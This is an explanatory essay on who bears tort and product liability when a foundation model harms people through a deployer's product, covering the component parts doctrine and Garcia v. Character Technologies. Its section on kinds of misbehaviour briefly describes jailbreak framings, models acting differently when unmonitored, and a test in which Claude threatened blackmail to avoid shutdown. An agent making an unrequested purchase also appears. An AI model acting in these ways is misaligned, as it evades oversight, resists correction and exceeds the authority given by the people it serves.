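# Who Answers When a Foundation Model Misbehaves in a Deployer's Product

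## Who is involved between a model and the person it harms?

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and that many businesses can adapt to many uses. The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, trains the model and then releases it or sells access to it. Most people encounter the model inside another company's product, such as a shop's chat assistant or a bank's help line. That company is the deployer, and the person who interacts with its product is the user. If the product deceives the user or gives advice that injures someone, the person harmed will often have to rely on tort law, the mostly judge-made rules that let people recover money from those who wrongfully injure them.

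In the United States, liability for these harms is mostly a matter of tort law because there is still little regulation of foundation models, as Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. American courts have begun to hear a first large batch of suits. Most of those he lists are against OpenAI over ChatGPT, which OpenAI both develops and deploys. When the developer and deployer are separate companies, each can blame the other.

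### From training to the customer

Suppose a travel agency wants a website assistant that answers questions and books trips. Training a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*), so the agency builds on someone else's model.

The developer of that model first collected and filtered an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. A model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights, which start out more or less random. A learning algorithm feeds in part of a sentence, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. It repeats this for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can do little but continue a text. To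 turn it into an assistant, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers, on human feedback, and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. The developer also trains in most safeguards against dangerous requests at this stage. No engineer writes the rule by which the finished model answers a given question, and nobody can simply read that rule off the weights afterwards, so a developer finds out what its model does largely by testing it.

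The agency can get the model in two main ways. One is paid access, where the weights stay on computers the developer owns or rents. The agency's software sends each customer's message through an application programming interface (API), a channel between two programs, and receives the answer. The developer can watch this traffic for suspicious patterns, demand proof of identity, change the model, or cut the agency off. If the agency pays for fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of data, the developer also controls the adapted copy.

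Developers have not always made full use of this power. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, described a market with few if any checks on who customers were or what they intended, and with standard-form contracts for smaller customers. Some developers have since become stricter. OpenAI now has a verification procedure for organisations that use its API, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have initially limited some of their most powerful models to selected customers.

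The other way is to download the weights, if the developer has published them. Anyone can then copy the model, alter it and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot recall those copies, see how they are used or fix flaws found later, and a person with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards with further training. The agency may still lack the training data and much of the documentation, which the developer can withhold.

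Either way, the agency has only a model, and it needs a system. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. The agency writes system instructions, which the model receives before the customer's first message. These might tell it to discuss only travel and to promise refunds only on the agency's terms. The agency may also have the model fine-tuned on past conversations. It decides who may use the assistant and connects tools, such as the reservation database and the payment service. The possible damage depends largely on these tools. An assistant that cannot pay for anything can only misinform, but one that can pay may also buy things without being told to. In 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent bought a dozen eggs for $31 on a journalist's credit card without his instruction.

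| | Paid access | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer, including fine-tuned copies | Deployer, for its own copy |
| Training data | Developer; deployer supplies any data for its own fine-tuning | The same |
| System instructions | Deployer, as far as the developer allows | Deployer |
| Tools | Deployer chooses what to connect | Deployer |
| Logs of use | Developer can log every call; deployer can log its own product | Deployer, if it keeps any |
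| Choice of users | Deployer, subject to the developer's power to refuse access | Deployer |

The customer controls only what she types and whether she acts on the reply. There may also be someone who never used the product, such as a hotel that turns guests away because of a booking the assistant invented. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls this person the recipient. Real chains often include more parties. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) also counts suppliers of computing power and data, and intermediaries that fine-tune or monitor models for others.

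The European Union's AI Act uses "deployer" in a narrower sense. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act separates three roles. A model provider develops the general-purpose model, a system provider supplies an application built for some purpose, and a deployer uses a system under its own authority. If a software firm builds the booking assistant and sells it to the agency, the firm is the system provider and the agency is the deployer. If the agency builds the assistant itself, it is both. The Act follows the method of European product-safety law, which puts many duties on a supplier before anyone uses the product, so it has to distinguish supplying a system from using one. An American tort court has less need of that distinction because it can look at what each business did. American writers therefore tend to name the business in the middle by its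 function, and Ramakrishnan uses "downstream developers" or "operators". In the broad sense, a "deployer" is a business that puts a developer's model to work in its own product, service or operations, which covers both the Act's system provider and its deployer.

### Three kinds of misbehaviour

A *hidden disposition* is a tendency that a model acquires in training, that appears only in some conditions, and that ordinary testing does not reveal. A booking assistant would have one if it stated every fee in the agency's trial runs but concealed fees from paying customers. This concern has some basis, since Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that AI agents can follow instructions when they expect to be monitored and behave differently when they do not.

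A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A user might present a harmful request as a scene in a novel, or claim to be running an authorised safety test. If it works, the user has deliberately made the model do something its developer trained it to refuse.

*Emergent misbehaviour* is harmful conduct that nobody trained for or asked for, and that appears after a model is adapted or placed in a new setting. Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal and access to the emails of a simulated company. Claude found a plan in the emails to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information it had also found there unless the company dropped the plan. Nobody had asked it to blackmail anyone, and without access to the emails it would not have had the information to do so.

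The distinction matters for liability because each kind of misbehaviour draws attention to a different party. A hidden disposition comes from the developer's training, a jailbreak requires a user who wants the forbidden result, and emergent misbehaviour often results from something the deployer changed or connected. This sorting is only preliminary, since one incident can belong to two categories, as when a jailbreak works only because the deployer's fine-tuning had weakened the safeguards.

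### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose the travel assistant tells a customer that her medicine is safe to take before a scuba dive, and she is injured.

Her most dependable claim is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable injury to others. Ramakrishnan regards it as the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. The injured woman has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused her injury. She might argue that the developer tested the model too little for dangerous medical advice, and that the agency should have kept the assistant from answering any medical questions.

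The duty is broad for bodily injury but much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. This is a problem here because a model that deceives people often costs them only money, as with the $31 of eggs. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer, who cannot recover damages from anyone under current negligence rules. He proposes that courts extend the duty to cover AI conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, but they have not yet done so.

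Strict products liability works differently. A business that sells or distributes a defective product answers for the physical harm the defect causes, however careful it was, and so does every other commercial seller in the chain. The standard American statement of the rule is the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, whose Section 5 deals separately with makers of component parts. Courts have not settled whether software, or a model, is a "product" at all. If it is, the claimant has to show one of three defects:

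- A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's intended design, like a single bottle with a crack in it. Ramakrishnan doubts that this category suits the flaws of foundation models.
- A *design defect* is a danger built into every unit by the way the product was designed. Some courts weigh the risks of the design against its usefulness, and others ask whether the product was less safe than consumers would expect.
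- *Failure to warn* is liability for not telling buyers or users of a danger the seller knew of or could have known of.

Strict products liability is less strict than its name suggests, because a court weighing a design's risks against its benefits, or deciding whether a warning was adequate, reasons much as it would in a negligence case. A claimant who chooses products liability may still end up arguing about what a sensible developer would have done.

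AI causes the most disagreement over foreseeability. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system can be explained. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out the existing law for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, whose earlier statements on other technologies English judges have adopted. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that, on this account of the law, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms downstream. Whether a harm is unforeseeable depends a good deal on how one describes it. Nobody could have predicted the assistant's exact sentence about the exact medicine, but it is easy to predict that a chat assistant will sooner or later give someone dangerous medical advice.

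Ramakrishnan takes the broader description and adds that releasing a model may itself be the careless act if the developer knows that it can neither predict nor prevent dangerous behaviour. He draws on a 2014 case outside AI, in which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. This suggests that defence lawyers do not trust the unpredictability argument, though it does not show how a court would rule.

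The injured diver must show that the defendant's *carelessness* caused the injury, not just that the model did. If the developer's fault was too little testing, the diver has to show that more testing would have led it to fix the model or hold it back. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favours strict liability, thinks many claims will fail on this requirement because models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In failure-to-warn cases, for example, some courts presume that the injured person would have heeded a proper warning. He seems right about what courts tend to do, but causation is harder to sort out when two companies are involved. The developer can say that the agency's instructions produced the bad advice, and the agency can blame the model. Logs may help to settle the dispute, but the developer will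 have none if the agency runs downloaded weights.

### Many hands

These difficulties reflect what scholars call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, when the typical case was a program written by a team, perhaps with some components from elsewhere. Cobbe and colleagues argue that the problem has since changed. A software company used to assemble its components into one product and control the whole. Now several organisations each keep running their own part as a service while the product is in use, and each may know little about the others, even those one or two steps away. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit on what each organisation knows the "accountability horizon".

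In the travel example, the developer understands its model's limitations and known failures but has little idea that a travel agency's customers are asking about medicines. The agency knows its customers but is probably less technically capable than the developer. The customer knows about her dive and her prescription, but nothing about either company's tests. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge does not pass down such a chain: companies keep it confidential, they do not know that they have created a risk, or the risk arises only when the parts work together.

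The first of these reasons is a choice, and law can change it by requiring disclosure. The other two are harder to fix, because no rule can make a company pass on what it does not know. Someone should still pay for the harm, despite the many-hands problem. Tort law has long dealt with injuries that have several causes, and it can let the injured person collect from one party, which can then seek a share from the rest. But the problem does undermine the habit of looking for a single culprit. Beatriz Botero Arcila, in a 2025 report for Mozilla, proposes as a baseline that every party in the chain should be liable for its own demonstrable fault, with easier access to evidence for claimants and a lighter burden of proof. She would keep stricter rules for some cases. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI liability along value chain* (2025) quotes her explanation that evidence matters so much because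 an accident may come from several mistakes at once, which the opacity of AI systems makes hard to find.

Her baseline still needs a way to decide what counts as each party's fault. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, draws factors for this from the law on component suppliers. They include the parties' relative expertise, the stage at which a precaution would be most efficient, the context of deployment, whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use, and how far each party took part in the harmful outcome. These factors can conflict. In the diving case, expertise favors holding the developer responsible, while knowledge of the context favors holding the agency responsible.

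The claimant may be the injured customer, a recipient who never used the assistant, or an agency that has already paid one of them and wants the developer to reimburse it. When a foundation model causes harm through a deployer's product, which party should pay, to whom, and for which kind of failure? The failure may be a disposition that testing missed, a safeguard that a user broke, or conduct that emerged only after the deployer adapted the model or put it in a new setting.

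## When does the maker of a part answer for the finished product?

American courts have long had to decide who pays when one company's part ends up in another company's dangerous product. Under the component parts doctrine, the maker of a sound part is not liable for a defective finished product unless it substantially participated in integrating the part into that product.

The manufacturer of a finished product answers for all of it, including the parts it bought from others, so in most accidents the part maker's liability never comes up. *Reflections on Current Limits on Component and Raw Material Supplier Liability* (Mansfield, 1995) lists the situations in which someone does bring a claim against the part's maker. The manufacturer may be insolvent, or it may have employed the injured person, who must then usually claim through workers' compensation instead of tort. The time limit for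 suing the manufacturer may have run out, or it may have already paid and want some of the money back. The part's maker is therefore often the only defendant left who can pay, and judges know this when they decide how far its duties go.

### The two routes in Section 5

Under Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a company that sells components is liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

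- (a) The component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
- (b) The seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the design of the product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

Route (a) is ordinary products liability. *Product Liability* (Fischer 2002) uses a truck tyre as an example of the easy cases. If the tyre has a flaw and bursts, its maker is liable no matter who built the truck. Route (b) covers a part that works as it should but becomes dangerous because of how somebody combined it with everything else. The injured person then has to prove all three elements. A seller that helped to design a badly guarded machine would not be liable under (b) for an accident unrelated to the guard.

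The drafters wrote in comment a to Section 5 that it would be unjust and inefficient to hold the seller of a sound part liable only because its customer used the part badly. To protect itself, the seller would have to learn enough about the customer's product to review decisions that were already the customer's responsibility. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025), a model jury instruction, requires the injured person to prove one of the two routes to liability, even though California courts call the doctrine a defence.

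### A sound press in an unsafe line

The facts of the Supreme Court of Tennessee's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) show the difference between a part and a whole. Davis was a labourer at a Sharp factory in Memphis that made microwave ovens. Komatsu presses on his line stamped metal sheets and punched holes in them, while robots moved the sheets along and unloaded the finished pieces. Another company, Orii, had drawn the line's layout to Sharp's specifications.

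Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam across its front that stopped the line if anything interrupted the beam. In this layout, the unloading robot stood in the path of the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. In September 1996, Davis noticed misshapen pieces during a test run and stopped the line. A technician cleared a scrap of metal from the press and walked back to the master control panel. Davis reached between the posts of the disabled curtain to remove a scrap, and the technician restarted the line. An alarm sounded, but Davis said he did not hear it. The press crushed his dominant hand, and he lost three fingers and half of his thumb.

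Davis sued Komatsu and Orii, and settled with Orii. His expert witness said that the metal guard was inadequate, the alarm was too quiet, the delay before the restart was too short, and the operator at the panel could not see every work station. On cross-examination, the expert made clear that he was criticising the line, not the press on its own. The federal trial court ruled for Komatsu. It found that the presses were not unreasonably dangerous when they left the factory, and that Sharp's installation and the disabled light curtain caused the injury.

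The federal appeals court then asked the Supreme Court of Tennessee whether the state's law included a component parts doctrine. The Tennessee court answered that it did, noted that every court that had faced the issue had adopted the doctrine, and adopted Section 5 as an accurate statement of it. For route (a), the court could rely on a state statute that counts makers of component parts as manufacturers. For route (b), it reasoned from a provision that frees a manufacturer from liability when someone later alters a safe product in an unforeseeable way. A company that helped design its part into the finished product can hardly claim that the result was unforeseeable. The court did not decide whether Komatsu should win, although both sides pressed it to, because the appeals court had asked only about the rule.

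### What counts as taking part

Route (b) depends on what "substantial participation" means, and comment e gives three examples. A manufacturer may invite the seller to design a part that will perform specifically in the finished product. It may ask the seller to help change the finished product's design so that the part fits. Or the seller may play a large role in deciding which part best suits the product. Building a part to the buyer's specifications is not enough, and technical service or advice about the part is not enough by itself. For instance, a Komatsu technician had installed the presses at Sharp, but that looks like technical service rather than helping to design the line.

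Designing a part for a particular product differs from building it to a customer's specifications in who made the decisions that turned out to be dangerous, though the two can look much alike. *The Buck Stops Here*, an article in the Florida Bar Journal, describes *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell*, a 1996 New Jersey case in which a metal fabricator built a tank to specifications that included holes for safety devices. The tank went into a larger system without the devices. The court did not expect the fabricator to attach them or to warn the system's users. But the article also notes that courts have held suppliers liable for following a specification they knew to be unreasonably dangerous.

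*Toshiba International Corporation v. Shannon Henry and Teresa Henry*, a 2004 case in the Texas Court of Appeals, tested how much advice a seller may give. At Alcoa's aluminium plant, a Toshiba inverter controlled the speed of a machine that wound up scrap metal. A single switch on Alcoa's control panel selected slow or fast, and if the switch failed to make contact, the inverter received the signal for fast. Shannon Henry had just taped scrap to the winder when it started at the wrong speed. He backed away, caught his trousers in hydraulic lines and fell.

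A jury awarded the Henrys $430,610, but the Texas Court of Appeals reversed the award. The Henrys had argued that Toshiba participated in the design by supplying a telephone number for questions and a 46-page manual with wiring instructions. The manual was a generic one for a device that could also run a fan, a water pump or a rock crusher, and Toshiba had no say in how Alcoa arranged its switches. Fischer describes a case at the other extreme, in which a company that supplied all the components of a cattle feeder could be liable for leaving out a cover over the trough and auger, because it had in effect designed the feeder. The amount of help seems to matter less than whether the seller helped to make choices about the particular product that hurt someone.

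### Raw materials and the cost of information

A supplier of sand or silicone usually has even less influence on the finished product than a maker of valves. The *bulk supplier rule* applies the component parts doctrine to raw materials that a supplier sells in bulk for further processing, as the judges explained in the Supreme Court of California's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), an asbestos case that they decided on other grounds. They took the conditions from *Artiglio v. General Electric*, a 1998 Californian case about silicone in breast implants. The supplier owes no duty of care to consumers of the finished product if:

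1. the material is not inherently dangerous;
2. the supplier sells it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer;
3. the manufacturing process substantially changes it; and
4. the supplier has only a limited role in creating the finished product.

Contaminated material, by contrast, is defective in itself and falls under route (a). But the silicone supplier in *Artiglio* was not held liable, even though it knew how the manufacturer was using its silicone.

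This last result needs justification, since a supplier that knows about a danger could mention it. Mansfield offers one based on the cost of information. He was not neutral, having represented the chemical company DuPont in suits over medical implants, but that does not affect whether his argument is sound.

He starts from the idea that every seller has two things to offer, the product and information about its safety. Consumers cannot easily buy the information separately, because people can use it without paying and it is hard to price. Products liability law therefore makes the manufacturer supply warnings with the product. But a manufacturer's cheap, general-purpose valves may go into hundreds of machines, and studying the dangers of each machine could cost far more than the valves are worth. If the law required those studies, the price might rise until nobody bought the valves. The company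 that builds a log-splitter needs to study only one machine, and it can hire an expert and spread the cost over all the log-splitters it sells.

From this, Mansfield derives a rule that he thinks explains the decisions better than the word "defective" does. A missing warning can itself be a defect, so calling a part "nondefective" does not settle whether its maker should have warned. Under his rule, if a danger accompanies most or all uses of the part, the part's maker may have to design around it or warn of it. If the danger accompanies only a special use, the manufacturer of the finished product is responsible, even if the part's maker could foresee the danger.

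The DuPont suits fit the argument well. Vitek made jaw implants partly from DuPont's Teflon and sold thousands of them between 1983 and 1988. Patients reported that the implants broke apart, and Vitek went bankrupt. Courts repeatedly dismissed the claims against DuPont. Fischer, a law professor, agrees with the courts, because researching the medical uses of Teflon would probably have cost DuPont more than it earned from selling small quantities to device makers. Having to do that research would have given DuPont a strong incentive to stop selling to them. Mansfield reports that raw-material suppliers did stop selling to the implant industry, because even the suits they won were expensive.

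The argument is much less convincing when the supplier already has the information. In *Crossfield v. Quality Control Equipment* (1993), a woman caught her gloved hand in the chain of a machine for cleaning pig intestines. The company that sold the replacement chain won, even though it had built such machines itself and had redesigned them to remove this hazard. Mansfield concedes that the usual reasons for sparing suppliers arguably fail on such facts. But he opposes even a duty to tell the buyer what the supplier knows, because a jury looking back can nearly always find some memo that an employee failed to pass on. That is a good reason to define the duty narrowly, but not to reject it when the supplier's knowledge is as specific as it was in *Crossfield*.

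Fischer would look for the "cheapest cost avoider", the company that can deal with the danger at the lowest cost. Sometimes one company can discover a danger most cheaply while another can most cheaply guard against it. In *Beauchamp v. Russell* (1982), a worker was clearing a jam in a box-stacking machine with the power cut when air left in the lines drove the plates shut on him. There was evidence that the maker of the air valve could have written a single warning suitable for every buyer. The court left it to a jury to decide whether the valve maker should have warned the machine's builder, who would then have had to make the machine safe.

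Mansfield can accept that result because trapped air was a danger in every use of the valve. But the cost test would also seem to favour a warning in *Crossfield*, where the seller had already paid to learn about the hazard. The test's weakness is that a company may have to guess its customer's costs before it knows what the law requires. Fischer accepts that no simple rule will settle every case, and would make an exception to the general protection for suppliers only where efficiency and fairness both favour liability.

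### Dangers the maker must still warn about

A part's maker has to warn its buyer about the dangers of the part itself, as Toshiba's manual did for the inverter. Toshiba did not have to warn Alcoa against wiring both speeds through one switch, because that danger came from Alcoa's own design. Under comment b to Section 5, a seller need not warn a sophisticated buyer that the part is unsuited to the buyer's special purpose. The Judicial Council of California notes that the doctrine gives no protection if the part injures someone who is using it as intended before anyone has built it into something else.

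There may be a further exception when the supplier knows vastly more than the buyer about the component's risks. Thompson Coe's *Component Suppliers*, on a law firm's website, reads comment b as allowing a duty to warn in that case. *The Buck Stops Here*, which argues for the doctrine, accepts much the same exception. The exception is hard to reconcile with *Crossfield*.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a product is harmless as delivered but needs a dangerous part from someone else. The US Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), which concerned pumps, blowers and turbines on three Navy ships. The manufacturers delivered much of this equipment without asbestos, and the Navy added it later. Two veterans, Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries, developed cancer. They apparently could not sue the Navy, and the asbestos makers had gone bankrupt,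 so they and their wives sued the equipment manufacturers for failing to warn them.

Lower courts had disagreed about such claims. Some held a manufacturer liable if it could foresee that someone would combine its product with a dangerous one. The justices thought this too broad, because manufacturers would have to imagine every possible combination and users would drown in warnings. Other courts accepted the "bare-metal defence", under which a manufacturer was never liable for a part that it had neither supplied nor installed. Six of the nine justices rejected that as well and chose a rule in between. A manufacturer has a duty to warn when:

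1. its product requires the incorporation of a part;
2. it knows or has reason to know that the combined product is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses; and
3. it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

A product "requires" a part if the manufacturer directs the buyer to add it, if the product would be useless without it, or if the manufacturer itself installs a part that it knows will need to be replaced with a similar one. The majority reasoned that the equipment maker often knows more about the combined product than the maker of the added part. The justices sent the case back for the trial court to apply the new test, without finding the manufacturers liable. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Integrated Product Manufacturer's Duty to Warn*, adds that the dangerous condition must have caused the plaintiff a foreseeable injury.

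Justice Gorsuch, writing for the three dissenters, preferred the older rule that a company must warn only about its own product. Someone who buys a butcher's knife, he wrote, expects warnings about knives, not about undercooked meat. He also doubted that courts could distinguish a part that a product requires from one that merely works best with it. That objection is fair, and a California case shows how much can depend on the distinction.

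In *O'Neil v. Crane Co* (2012), the family of a sailor who had died of an asbestos-related cancer sued the makers of valves and pumps on his aircraft carrier. The original asbestos seals had been replaced long before he came aboard, and other companies had made the replacements and the insulation. The Supreme Court of California held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use. Neither exception applied. The Navy's specifications called for asbestos, but there was no evidence that the valves and pumps needed it to work, and the manufacturers had made some without it.

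The two rulings therefore conflict less than their outcomes suggest, since the federal justices assumed that the equipment required asbestos. The California Supreme Court acknowledged in a footnote that the case for liability might be stronger if a product could not operate without a defective part, but said the policy objections would remain and declined to decide the point. The U.S. Supreme Court limited its rule to maritime law, partly because maritime courts have always taken special care to protect sailors. State courts can still choose their own rule, and the highest courts of New York and Maryland had adopted the middle approach before 2019.

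## Is a foundation model a component, and when is it defective?

The component parts doctrine reached chatbots in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III was fourteen when he began using Character A.I., an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted to the app and fell in love with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with the chatbot. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google.

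Google had neither made nor distributed the app, so Garcia had to connect the company to the death another way. She alleged that the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, developed the language model LaMDA as Google engineers, and that in 2021 Google refused to release it publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. By her account, the two men began working on their start-up while still at Google, where they also built the first version of the model behind Character A.I. In 2023 Google began supplying the start-up with cloud computing, including the specialised chips that ran its model. In August 2024 the start-up announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to the model, and Google rehired both founders.

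This does not quite match the usual split between a developer and a deployer, because Character Technologies was both. Google was further removed from the product, as the alleged source of the technology and the owner of the computers.

### How the court treated Google

Google asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Garcia had not identified any proprietary Google part in the app or any role for Google in integrating one. At that stage a judge takes the claimant's factual allegations as true and asks only whether they make liability plausible. The judge started with Section 5, which makes a part's maker liable either for a defect in the part or for substantially participating in a harmful integration.

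The judge first considered whether Google had supplied a component. If Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public, Google was not a component supplier. She cited *Levine v. Wyeth* (2010), in which brand-name drug companies had not supplied a "component" to generic manufacturers just because one of those manufacturers copied their label. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design of Character A.I. itself, and the judge found this allegation sufficient.

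On participation, the judge relied on the cloud services. Garcia alleged that the start-up needed them to build and maintain its product, and that the product would not have existed without Google's chips. The judge contrasted this with *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), in which a company had designed car seats with the car maker Saturn. Joint design did not by itself amount to substantial participation, because companies design most components to work inside a finished product.

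Garcia based her defect claim on the model's humanlike manner. The characters stuttered, said "uhm" and often insisted that they were real people. She alleged that integrating such a model made the app defective and caused her son's death, and the judge allowed the claim to proceed. This reasoning follows route (b), integration. The judge did not separately decide whether the model itself was defective, although Garcia could also have described its humanlike manner as a defect in the model.

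The parties settled in 2026, so nobody has tested the theory against evidence. The suits over ChatGPT will not test it either, because OpenAI both develops the model and sells the finished product.

### Which services make a supplier a participant?

In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman asked whether the ruling could make any company that offers a model for others to build on strictly liable for whatever harm the resulting product does. He worried that model makers might then refuse to let anyone else build on their models, which would leave the industry in even fewer hands. He added that he is not a specialist in products liability.

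The ruling is narrower than he feared. It does not cover a company whose published technology someone else imitates. Under *Bearint*, a claimant must show joint work on the component and also that its integration made the product defective and caused the harm. The judge decided only that Garcia could proceed with her claim.

These limits would protect an ordinary developer less than they seem to. A travel agency that pays for access to a model uses that very model, not something similar, so the developer has plainly supplied something. The remaining question is whether the developer participated in the agency's product. The judge's reliance on cloud services is a problem here, because every developer that sells access also hosts its model, and no customer's assistant would work without that hosting. If hosting were enough, Goldman would be close to right, since the developer would count as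 a participant in every customer's product. A developer that published its weights and gave up all control over them would not count as a participant.

Hosting should not be enough to meet the test in Section 5, which is about integrating a part into a product's *design*. A factory cannot run without electricity, but the power company does not help design what the factory makes. Section 5's drafters did not think that technical service alone met the test.

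A better criterion, whether the supplier tailored its services to the customer, appears later in the same ruling. There the judge also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted the start-up's wrongdoing. Google relied on the rule that selling routine services to a wrongdoer is not substantial assistance. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), for example, the US Supreme Court declined to hold social media platforms liable for services that terrorists used just like everyone else. The Florida judge distinguished that case because Garcia alleged that Google offered its services only to highly sophisticated customers and fitted them to Character Technologies' specific needs. Such tailoring is at least some evidence that a supplier helped make choices about a particular product.

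By that criterion, a fine-tuning service may or may not count as substantial participation. Suppose the travel agency uploads its past conversations to a standard tool, and nobody at the developer looks at what they are for. The developer has done about as much as Toshiba did when it supplied Alcoa with a generic manual. If the developer's staff instead choose the training examples, decide how the assistant should handle medical questions and test the result for the agency, they have designed a part for one specific product, which is one of the drafters' examples of substantial participation.

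Some developers also send engineers to work inside a client's business. An engineer who only keeps the connection running resembles the technician who installed Komatsu's presses. One who decides which tools the assistant may use, and which purchases it may make without approval, is helping to design the finished product. If those decisions made the product defective and someone was injured as a result, the developer could be liable even though its model was sound. Joint design did not count in *Bearint*, but the seat maker there was working on its own seats, while this engineer is working on the client's product. These are predictions from cases about machinery and car seats, and a court might draw the line elsewhere.

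Besides component law, claimants can use agency law to pursue a supplier, without having to show that anything was a component or even a product. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that the vendor of an AI screening tool had acted as an employer's agent.

### Is software a product?

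Strict liability under Section 5 applies only to products. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count when the context of their distribution and use is similar enough to that of tangible property. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. In one case, a claimant blamed a video game for inspiring a stabbing, and the court held that the harm came from the game's ideas, which were not a product.

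Courts disagree about whether apps are products. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a man hit by a Lyft driver argued that the company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product because his complaint concerned how the app worked, not any idea it expressed. Ramakrishnan notes that a Missouri appeals court also classed Lyft's app as a product in 2025, while a California trial court held in 2023 that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims against them proceed.

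The judge in *Garcia* held that Character A.I. was a product for claims based on defects in the app, but not for claims based on ideas or expressions within it. Garcia could therefore bring claims that the app did not check ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. Goldman thinks this distinction is illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He would hold that intangible things are never products.

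His criticism is stronger for a model than for an app. An age check is easy to separate from the words on the screen, but a language model supplied on its own has no age check or report button, and nearly all it does is produce words. Only the human mannerisms in Garcia's list came from the model itself, and they are hard to classify because "uhm" is both a design feature and an expression. The judge classified the app and did not ask whether the underlying model would also be a product, so her test may be easier to meet against a deployer than against the developer that supplied the model.

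Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should stop focusing on whether a product is tangible. She says they excluded services from strict liability largely to protect professionals such as doctors, architects and travel agents, whose work depends on individual judgement. Software that gives the same kind of answer to millions of people does not need that protection. She also argues that products liability has always expanded to meet new dangers. The spread of cars in the early twentieth century led courts to let injured drivers sue manufacturers they had no contract with, and mass production later led courts to adopt strict liability. In her view, courts should treat AI as a product because it can cause harm on a massive scale.

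The history is persuasive, but scale is an odd test of whether something is a product. A bank that gives all its customers the same bad advice can do widespread harm without selling a product. Sharkey's argument about professional judgement is stronger, because it explains why a standardised system should not get an exemption that courts made for individual professionals.

### What would be wrong with the model itself?

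If a court accepts that a model is a product, the injured person must show under route (a) that the model was defective before the deployer did anything with it. Comment c to Section 5 states that a basic raw material such as sand cannot be defectively designed. A supplier may contaminate sand, but nobody chose the properties of clean sand, so there is no better design to compare it with.

Like a seller of sand, the developer of a foundation model mostly does not know how buyers will use it. But the developer did choose some of the model's properties when it trained the raw model to be an assistant. If a model flatters people or agrees with their delusions, the examples and feedback used in that training may be the reason, and a different set of examples would be an alternative design in the ordinary sense.

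Ramakrishnan accepts only part of this. He would treat a model's system instructions as design, so a claimant could object to instructions that put great weight on pleasing the user. But he describes the weights as "discovered rather than designed", because the initial training is an automated search by trial and error. If the developer released a model with a hidden tendency that its instructions did not address, he thinks asking jurors about an alternative design would only confuse them. The real complaint would be that the developer tested too little.

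He is right about the initial training, but later training is different. A developer that rewards one kind of answer over another is choosing the behaviour it wants, even if it cannot say which weights will produce it, just as a steelmaker chooses the heat treatment without placing each crystal in the metal.

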